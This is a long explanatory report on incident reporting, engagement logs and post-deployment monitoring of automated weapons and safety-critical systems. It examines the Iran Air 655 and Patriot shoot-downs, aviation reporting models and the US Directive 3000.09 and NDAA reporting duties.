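# Incident Reporting and Post-Deployment Monitoring of Lethal and Safety-Critical AI Systems

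## What gets reported, what gets recorded, and who may look

Incident reporting means telling someone outside an organisation that one of its systems has caused harm, or nearly did. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to collect and review data on how a system behaves in use. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done both for decades. The rules for systems that use artificial intelligence are newer and differ sharply between fields. A carmaker in the United States must report certain crashes to a regulator, while an army that shoots down the wrong aircraft mostly reports the error internally. Such systems usually record much of what they do, but independent investigators may not be able to obtain the recordings or make sense of them.

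In a hypothetical case, an air-defence battery guards a port at night. Its radar picks up an object forty kilometres out to sea. Software joins the radar returns into a track, estimates the object's height, speed and heading, compares them with stored profiles and labels the track a cruise missile with 83 percent confidence. The operator's console shows a red symbol, a nineteen-second countdown and a recommendation to fire. She presses the consent button after eleven seconds. The interceptor hits a private aircraft with four people on board.

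An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against a target, from detection to effect. The engagement log is a time-stamped record of the sensor data, the system's outputs, what the operator saw and what the operator did. If the recorder was running, the battery now has one. The battery commander reports to headquarters, in two pages, that the crew followed procedure and the track behaved like a missile. Headquarters sends the ministry a shorter version, and the ministry publishes three sentences. Months later, an outside body asks what happened. An outside body is any reviewer independent of the operator and the manufacturer, such as a court, an accident investigator or a parliamentary committee. It may get the three sentences, a redacted copy of the two pages or, occasionally, the log.

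The most informative facts tend to go missing early. Suppose the software had labelled the track a civil aircraft six seconds before it switched to "missile", or that the console never displayed the 83 percent. An officer who saw only the screen could not report either fact, though the first would point to a fault in the classifier and the second to a fault in the console's design.

Because the operator had to press a button, the battery's software was working as a decision-support system, which proposes, ranks or describes targets or actions while a person formally decides. In automatic mode, the same battery would be an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once someone has activated it. The log matters in both modes, but in automatic mode there may be no operator whose memory can fill the gaps.

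### Reports, logs and monitoring

An incident is an event in which a system in service caused harm, or behaved in a way its users did not intend and that could have caused harm. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. The mislabelled aircraft would have been a near miss if the operator had not fired. Each law defines these terms in its own way, and the wording affects which events count.

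In an incident report, someone describes such an event to people outside the unit or company where it happened. A log is the raw record that a careful reader could use to check that description, and the two can differ widely. After the 1991 Gulf War, the project manager for Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, put its success rate against Iraqi Scud missiles at 70 percent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the two documents behind that figure. One was a spreadsheet that listed the date of each Scud launch, the units that engaged it and the result, but its entries did not always agree with the supporting records. The other covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, and its compilers had assumed that a Scud was destroyed unless someone found warhead damage on the ground. They could have reached the 70 percent figure without anyone lying, but a reader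 who had only the summary could not have discovered that assumption.

Monitoring means looking for problems before there is an incident to report. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* describes a case from the same war in which monitoring found a fault, but the correction came too late to prevent a fatal failure. A timing error in Patriot's software grew with every hour the system ran. Israeli crews used data recorders on the Patriots under their control, and two weeks before the failure the US Army learned from their data that accuracy fell after eight consecutive hours. American commanders had portable recorders too, but had decided against using them because they feared an unexpected shutdown. The Army corrected the software. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours searched the wrong patch of sky and missed an incoming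 Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Monitoring also depends on exposure data, which show how much people used the system, in miles, patients or engagements. These data are needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Ten wrong labels in a month would be alarming in an air-defense battery that tracked fifty objects but might be tolerable in one that tracked fifty thousand.

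### Who sends the report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides reporting systems into mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under a mandatory system, the law requires organisations to report certain events, usually to a government agency. A voluntary system invites reports, often with guidelines on what to send. Citizen reporting accepts reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

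Dixon and Frase take their evidence for mandatory reporting from hospitals. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over roughly the same period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, collected 176 from the state. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Joint Commission asks about events that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's "adverse events" seem to be a wider class. But differing definitions alone are unlikely to explain a sixtyfold gap. Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for statistics. Dixon and Frase quote the US agency that keeps a national database of voluntary patient-safety reports, which concedes that nobody can calculate the true frequency of such events from it.

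Mandatory reporting has gaps too, because organisations report little beyond what the law names. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, gives an example from Kesari's research on data-breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data from notification, and companies then did not disclose breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

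Reports from the public can cover incidents that fall outside the legal definition, but only if they reach someone with authority. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and 10 percent told a government agency. The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely on people submitting press articles, so they omit events inside a barracks or an operating theatre that no journalist hears about.

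Dixon and Frase therefore want to combine mandatory reporting of a core set of incidents, a voluntary channel for other events, and an easy way for the public to report. All three would share a minimum set of fields so that the entries can be compared. They also propose an independent agency to investigate serious cases, and automatic data capture modelled on flight recorders, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical state when it fails. They concede that such recorders would raise worries about trade secrets and security. Most of the argument over recorders in weapons is about these worries, which are only a caveat for chatbots.

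The designer of a reporting system must also decide who learns the sender's name. In an open system, everyone may know it; in a confidential one, the recipient knows it and protects it; in an anonymous one, only the sender knows it. The choice depends on the system's purpose. Wei and Heim distinguish safety learning from accountability and find that systems rarely achieve both, because people who expect a fine for an honest report will not write one. The reports lost this way are mostly about near misses. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Mandatory rules generally target the incidents that cause major harm.

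### The aviation model

Civil aviation deals with the conflict by running separate systems. Aircraft carry flight recorders to help investigators. When an aircraft crashes, an independent authority investigates under *Annex 13* (2024), the accident-investigation standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Crews in the United States can report anything short of a crash to NASA in confidence.

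Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The state where the accident happened must investigate it or delegate the investigation. The investigating authority must be independent of the state's aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Investigators get unrestricted access without delay to all evidence, including the flight recorders. The states where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the operator's state, may each send a representative, who can attend the read-out of the recorders. A state whose citizens died has weaker rights. Its expert may visit the scene and receive the facts that the investigating state has approved for release. The investigating state should publish the final report within twelve months if possible.

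In return for this access, investigators keep some records confidential. Cockpit voice recordings and witness statements may not be used for other purposes, such as prosecution, unless a designated national authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. The public never hears the cockpit audio. Courts can hold proceedings separately from the investigation.

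Near misses count as well. ICAO distinguishes an accident from a "serious incident" only by the result, and a state must investigate serious incidents involving any aircraft above 2,250 kilograms. The 2024 edition extends the annex to certified remotely piloted aircraft, a change set to apply from 26 November 2026. The annex does not cover military drones, because the convention behind it applies only to civil aircraft.

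Annex 13 does cover a civil airliner shot down by a missile, but the model is weakest there because the investigating state may be the one that fired. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some states had ended investigations early or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so safety reports came late or never. Its Council adopted an amendment, applicable from November 2028, that restates investigators' right to all evidence. The amendment also suggests, but does not require, that a state with a conflict of interest hand the case to another state or invite observers. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that crashes in conflict zones, or with a connection to defence or intelligence, make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report.

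The confidential channel grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the approach to Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. That crew told its company, which told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

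The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wanted such reports but could punish the people who wrote them. So it paid NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic fills in a form with an identification strip at the top. NASA stamps the strip, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Two specialists screen each report within three days, according to Hooey's briefing *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), and analysts delete names, companies and other identifying details before a report enters the public database.

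The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives people a legal incentive to report. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use one in enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record a finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a person who reported to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them with the names attached.

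By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had issued over 8,150 safety alerts. People who copy the system sometimes forget its limits. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports, and Hooey, who directs the system, says it is not for whistleblowing or enforcement.

ASRS is also hard to copy in other fields. Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard of voluntary reporting, but note that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a rail version that NASA also runs. They doubt that AI companies, which guard technical data from competitors, would be more willing to join. A military version would need an equivalent of NASA with clearance to read the reports, no power to discipline, and the trust of the soldiers who write them. A 2026 US bill nonetheless models incident reporting for autonomous weapons on aviation reporting.

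### Six questions and five parts of access

A missile battery can be compared with a robotaxi or a heart monitor by asking the same six questions about each. The answers are very different even between aviation's two channels.

| Question | Accident investigation under Annex 13 | Confidential reports to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft; also serious incidents | Anything a person thinks unsafe, except accidents and crimes |
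| Who must send it? | Normally the state where the event happened | Nobody |
| By when? | With minimum delay, even if details are missing | No deadline, but ten days to qualify for the penalty waiver |
| What must someone record and keep? | Flight-recorder data, under a companion annex; the state must also preserve the wreckage and other evidence | Only the reporter's narrative, without names |
| Who outside may see the raw record? | Investigators and the representatives of the states involved | NASA's analysts; the public sees the edited version |
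| What can that body do? | Publish causes and recommend changes | Send alerts and publish reports |

The fifth question needs care because permission to look can be of little use. An outside body has usable access if it can obtain a record, read it, trust it, put it in context and act on it. Suppose a parliamentary committee wants the log of the invented shoot-down. The committee needs a legal power to demand the file, and must use it before the unit records over the log. It may need the manufacturer's own software and an engineer with a security clearance to read the file. To trust the file, it must be able to tell whether anyone has altered or trimmed it, which depends on technical features such as synchronised clocks and tamper-evident storage. For context, it would want the software version, the crew's orders and training, and the exposure data, which show how many tracks the battery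 labelled that month and how many of those labels were wrong.

Legislators most often leave out the power to act on what is found, which need not include the power to punish. As Dixon and Frase point out, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. It publishes its findings, and regulators with the power to give orders can act on them. A committee that read the whole log in a closed room, but could neither publish a finding nor pass it to someone able to take the battery out of service, would leave the battery on duty with the same software.

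## Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shoot-downs: engagement records examined afterwards

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Highly automated systems had tracked all three aircraft, and military investigators later examined the records.

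Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, applied rules written by people rather than learned from data. One Aegis rule labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). An investigator can look up such a rule and see that an airliner at 12,000 feet could not have met it. A classifier trained on data may contain no readable rule, so investigators would depend even more on a recording of its inputs and outputs. Crews in the older cases also had only seconds to act on information from a screen or a colleague, and that problem has not changed.

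### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Its departure airport, Bandar Abbas, served both civil and military aircraft. The Pentagon's investigation, usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

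The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", because standing orders required that label for every track coming out of Iran. The ship also queried the aircraft's transponder, a radio device that replies automatically with a code, and received a reply in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another operator put that label on the large display.

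The captain's air-warfare officer told the task-force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire. The aircraft did not answer the warnings. Somewhere inside 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later.

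The airliner had climbed without interruption since take-off, inside its assigned air corridor.

| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the Aegis tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode II, code 1100 | Mode III, code 6760, throughout |
| Altitude 20 miles away | Falling, according to two operators | Rising |
| Altitude 15 miles away | 7,700 feet, according to an air controller | 11,000 feet |
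| Altitude around the time of firing | 7,800 feet and falling | Above 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed around the time of firing | 445 knots | 380 knots |

### What the tapes settled

A courier took the magnetic tapes off the ship two days after the shoot-down, and the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. Analysts there copied the tapes, losing less than 1 percent of one non-critical tape, and sent Fogarty their first results on 8 July. The tapes held data from the radar, the weapons-control computers and the command computers. The analysts could use this data to work out where the aircraft was, which buttons most of the operators had pressed and what their consoles could have shown them. Fogarty's team then put the testimony and the tape data on one timeline, so that each recollection appeared next to the data recorded for that moment.

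This method produced a plausible explanation for the false F-14 identification. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his indicator picked up replies from a fixed range and did not follow the aircraft. He left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. By then it was probably picking up replies from the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. Nobody identified the source of the reply, but the tapes contained no Mode II reply from the airliner.

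The tapes also accounted for one of the wrong altitudes. The supervisor of the air controllers remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and a range of six miles. It did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell toward the sea. He seems to have remembered a real reading but placed it before the impact.

The error had already gone up the chain of command. The ship's written report that day described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly described an aircraft outside its usual corridor, diving at more than 500 miles per hour. Several of the ship's crew shared this version, and it would have been hard to disprove from their testimony alone. The best other evidence came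 from the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, which had no data tapes. Members of its crew remembered the aircraft climbing, and two said they had taken it for an airline flight.

### What the tapes left open

The tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft's altitude was falling when his own console would have shown it rising. Fogarty offered two possible explanations, both compatible with the tapes. The first, "scenario fulfillment," drew on analysis by a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who came at his request after the hearings had closed. On this account, the coordinator was convinced that he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The second was that he called out ranges, which really were falling as the aircraft approached, and others took them for altitudes, or that he mixed up the two numbers on his screen.

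The Navy could not extract data from the part of Aegis that ran the senior officers' displays, so nobody could reconstruct what Rogers, his air-warfare officer or his tactical action officer did at their consoles. The air-warfare officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending. The readout in front of him would have contradicted them, but his testimony is the only evidence of whether he looked at it. The ship taped its radio circuits, but the report's list of recorded circuits does not include internal circuits 15 and 16, over which the coordinator made his reports. Investigators had to rely on witnesses' memories for his words and their timing.

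Some of the crew may also have had figures for the wrong aircraft, because a track number was reused. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. Three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft at least 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two of his shipmates later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that reasoning did not cover the reuse of 4474. The theory does not explain the altitude, though, because the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked.

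The officers who reviewed the evidence also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The recordings could not show what Rogers would have done if he had been given the correct altitude. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the altitude report would have been decisive either way, since an unidentified aircraft was still closing on a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings.

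After part of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors were at fault, not Aegis. The sensors had worked, but the large displays could not show altitude in real time, and the transponder indicator did not follow the aircraft that its operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at both, and Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. When Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, released the findings, Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The promised display changes imply that Crowe and Carlucci did not blame the sailors alone.

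### Who controlled the evidence

Fogarty was the director of policy and plans at Central Command, which was responsible for the ships in the Gulf. He reported to Crist, who passed the findings to Crowe with comments, and Crowe passed them to Carlucci. Each reviewer could reject an opinion or a recommendation. Crowe was reviewing an investigation that had contradicted his public statements. He did not suppress the contradiction, but he lacked the independence that civil aviation requires of its accident investigators.

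The report survives in a heavily redacted version, apparently the text the Pentagon released in August 1988, and a fuller, declassified version. Comparing the two shows what readers could not check in 1988.

The Pentagon released the finding that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, but deleted nearly all of the rules. It also released the ship's radio warnings, in two of which the crew told the airliner that the Vincennes was in international waters. It withheld a one-line finding that the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight with the gunboats. The rules allowed this only in limited circumstances, such as the pursuit of a hostile force that was still an imminent threat.

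The redactions also hid evidence of confusion at the consoles. The officer who coordinated the ship's air defence repeatedly pressed "engage" without first selecting a weapon. Because he had not completed the authorisation, another operator pressed a button 23 times to request a guidance radar, without success. The public version disclosed that the coordinator had not finished qualifying for his post, but not what happened when he did the job. It also omitted the list of recorded voice circuits, so an outsider could not have noticed that the internal ones were missing.

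The fuller version lacks a paragraph by Crowe that appears in the redacted copy held by the U.S. Department of Defense. In it, Crowe argued against an administrative censure that Crist had given to an unnamed officer, because such a letter is supposed to be private and the publicity had made that impossible. Carlucci told Crist to withdraw the censure.

Later researchers had to rely on the records available to them. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, a page in an online archive of government documents, includes a 263-page thesis from 1992 on the organisational causes of the shoot-down. The thesis draws on the unclassified Fogarty report and the transcripts of Senate hearings.

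Fogarty did not have the evidence that Iran controlled, including the airliner's flight recorders, wreckage and passenger list, which the United States requested through diplomatic channels. A cockpit recording might have shown whether the pilots heard the warnings. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening to the distress frequency. Crowe nevertheless called the failure to monitor it "significantly negligent".

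Fogarty's timeline lists five calls on the military distress frequency, some of them addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and four on the civil distress frequency, including one from the Sides. The Vincennes addressed its civil calls to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Fogarty found such warnings ambiguous, because a pilot could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant. ICAO held a separate inquiry, and Iran sent it a technical report on the shoot-down, which Fogarty's team also obtained. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, ICAO found that the Americans had sent their warnings on the wrong frequency and addressed them to a non-existent Iranian F-14. That description fits only some of the calls in Fogarty's timeline.

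The United States eventually paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the two shoot-downs, the system classified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. Three aircrew died, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies one as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly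 Fire Deaths*.

Patriot had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Britain's Board of Inquiry found that the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they were based on weapons from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Because the criteria were written down, the board could identify them as a contributory cause and recommend narrower ones.

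A transponder reply should have protected both aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that Mode IV, the military mode for telling friend from foe, had "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that the military had never committed to fixing it. Batteries also could not routinely combine their own tracks with those of other radars, and some had only a weak connection to their battalion headquarters.

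The Pentagon had asked the task force to understand the causes of every friendly-fire incident in the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005). The task force could not fully do so, and reported in its summary that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Fogarty had identified the data he could not recover, but the Patriot summary does not specify what was missing, so a reader cannot tell whether a recorder failed, nobody saved the data, or the batteries never captured it.

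The task force provided exposure data, but the failure rate depends on the denominator. Two shoot-downs are very few compared with the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, or with the millions of times the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft. But the summary describes only eleven occasions when a battery fired, nine at ballistic missiles and two at friendly aircraft, so the system was wrong in two of those eleven cases.

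SpaceNews took the summary to mean that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy. The task force described the system's operating mode as "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks, and said that crews had learned to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more control, but the Vincennes case weakens the argument for that, because the ship's computer had the right altitude and the crew overrode it with a wrong one. More control would help Patriot operators only if the display and the training gave them a reason to doubt the classification and enough time to act on that doubt.

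The United States also controlled most of the evidence about Patriot. An official from the Army office that manages the system served as the task force's government adviser and briefed it on which data were available and on the progress of the friendly-fire investigation. Raytheon, the manufacturer, briefed it on Patriot's performance. The task force also heard from the Air Force, the Center for Naval Analyses and the Army's inspector general, whose separate study the Arms Control Association had reported. The published list of briefings includes none from a British organisation, although one of the aircraft shot down was British.

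The public received about three pages of findings. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot compare those findings with the batteries' own data.

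## What the US military must already report about autonomous weapons

Military leaders ordered the inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs after people had died, whereas the Pentagon's standing policy on autonomous weapons applies mostly before a weapon enters service. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out who must approve such a weapon, how the armed services must test it and what they must monitor afterwards. It does not require anyone to report an incident. Congress has since added three reporting duties, which cover policy changes, approvals and waivers. None of them requires the military to tell Congress that a weapon has been fired.

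The policy dates from 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

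### Approval before use

The directive counts a weapon that can choose and engage its own targets as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, identify and rank them. Operators and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person approves each target. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

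An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior approvals. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering check the design. Among other things, it must limit engagements in time and area and take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition verify the test results, the operators' training and the legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

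A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from the approved ones. The directive does not define "substantially", so a service that retrained a target classifier every month would have to judge each time whether the change was large enough to require new reviews. An internal working group would advise only if the service asked. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who decides when a review is necessary.

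Many weapons are exempt from senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised weapons that select only equipment as targets and defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Similar exemptions cover the defence of drones and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis would mostly fit within these exemptions, even though both have been involved in mistaken shootdowns. The testing and monitoring rules still apply to exempt weapons, and Pentagon guidance must require the services to document why a weapon qualifies.

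Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. If it is part of a weapon that an operator controls, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior reviews. If it is a separate planning tool, it may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

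Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The testing rules still apply under a waiver, but no senior official has to confirm that the service followed them.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

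### Monitoring after fielding

The directive defines the kind of event an incident report would describe. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A "failure" can result from human error, a poor interface, faulty code, jamming or decoys, among other causes. Lawyers could base a reporting rule on these two definitions, but the directive uses them only to set goals for design and testing.

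It also requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technology and the data behind it. It does not specify who these personnel are or mention outside bodies. It also does not list the data a weapon must record or set a retention period for it. A service could arguably meet the requirement with good documentation of the software and its training data, even if the weapon erased its engagement log after every mission.

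The monitoring rules are more specific about purpose. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester, sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Each service must watch for changes in its weapons' design or surroundings that call for more testing. Before approving fielding, the senior reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures.

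Suppose an enemy used decoys that a drone's software mistook for missile launchers. The service should notice, retest the software and correct it, and a substantial correction would need another senior review. All of this would happen inside the department. The directive sets no deadline for any of these steps, even though in 1991 the Army corrected the Patriot timing fault a day too late despite two weeks' warning.

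### What Congress receives

Congress has used three editions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, to require information about the directive. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists these requirements as *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The information goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

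| Defence act | What triggers the duty | Deadline | What the committees receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | A change to the directive | 30 days after the change | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it |
| 2025, section 1066 | None; the report is annual | 31 December each year, from 2025 to 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, granted a waiver, under review or not approved |
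| 2026, section 1061 | A waiver | 30 days after the waiver | Written notice of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

The briefing on changes covers only the policy, and a new version could be in force for a month before the committees hear about it. In a letter of 12 June 2026, sent before the briefing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the rewritten directive would prevent friendly fire. He requested answers within two weeks, though one senator's letter cannot compel them. Gallego argued that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an incident involving allied troops or local civilians, so an adversary might deliberately provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

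The annual report responds to secrecy about the reviews. Officials had said little publicly about which weapons had passed, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The list of weapons not approved may be the most informative part because it could show whether the reviews ever stop a weapon. The act for 2026 extended the lists to legal reviews, so the committees should also learn whether the Pentagon waived a legal review or a weapon failed one.

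Although section 1066 describes a report on "approval and deployment", the required lists contain almost nothing about deployment. The Pentagon does not have to report how many weapons it has fielded, where they are or how often they have fired. The lists also omit weapons exempt from senior review, which would include most air-defence systems. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish it.

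When the Pentagon uses a waiver to rush a weapon into use, notice can reach the committees in time for them to ask about it. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not notify the committees again if it extends the waiver beyond the expected period. After the first year, each annual report covers only the time since the last one, so it might not include an older waiver either. A weapon with a six-month waiver could stay in service for years after a single notice.

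The annual lists and waiver notices also depend on which weapons the directive requires to undergo senior review. Both laws apply to any successor document, so the Pentagon cannot avoid them by replacing the directive. But it could exempt more weapons from that review. The committees would then receive shorter lists and fewer waiver notices, even if the military was using more autonomous weapons.

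Congress set a stricter reporting rule for cyber weapons. The defence secretary must notify congressional committees within 48 hours of a military department using an approved cyber weapon, according to PolicyRisk's *§396 Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons*. A similar rule for every autonomous engagement might be impractical, since an air-defence battery under attack can fire many times in an hour. Reporting only unintended engagements would be much less of a burden, and a Senate draft of the next defence act would create a repository for such incidents.

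Section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2023) requires notice to Congress of "sensitive military operations", mainly lethal and capture operations outside declared war zones. Congress might learn of a strike by an autonomous weapon this way, but only because of where the strike took place.

### Civilian casualties

The duty to report an individual engagement comes mainly from rules that apply to every weapon. Units must report suspected violations of the law of war up the chain of command, and the military's accident rules cover friendly fire. The main rule on civilian harm is the Pentagon's Instruction 3000.17 of December 2023, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*. Under it, commands collect reports of harm, including those from outside the military, and assess whether a US operation more likely than not caused the harm.

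In the defence act for 2018, Congress also required an annual report on civilian casualties, due each May. The report originally had to include the date, place, type of operation and estimated number of casualties for each operation with confirmed or reasonably suspected civilian casualties. Of the regular reports to Congress, this one comes closest to describing individual engagements by autonomous weapons. It does not cover near misses, or friendly fire that harms only soldiers.

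Those requirements did not include whether AI had helped find or recommend the target, and the instruction does not appear to require this either. A reader of the casualty report therefore could not tell AI-assisted strikes from others or compare their error rates. Adding a box to the form would help only if the person filling it in knew the answer. Software may have flagged a building days before a strike, and the pilot might have received only a set of coordinates.

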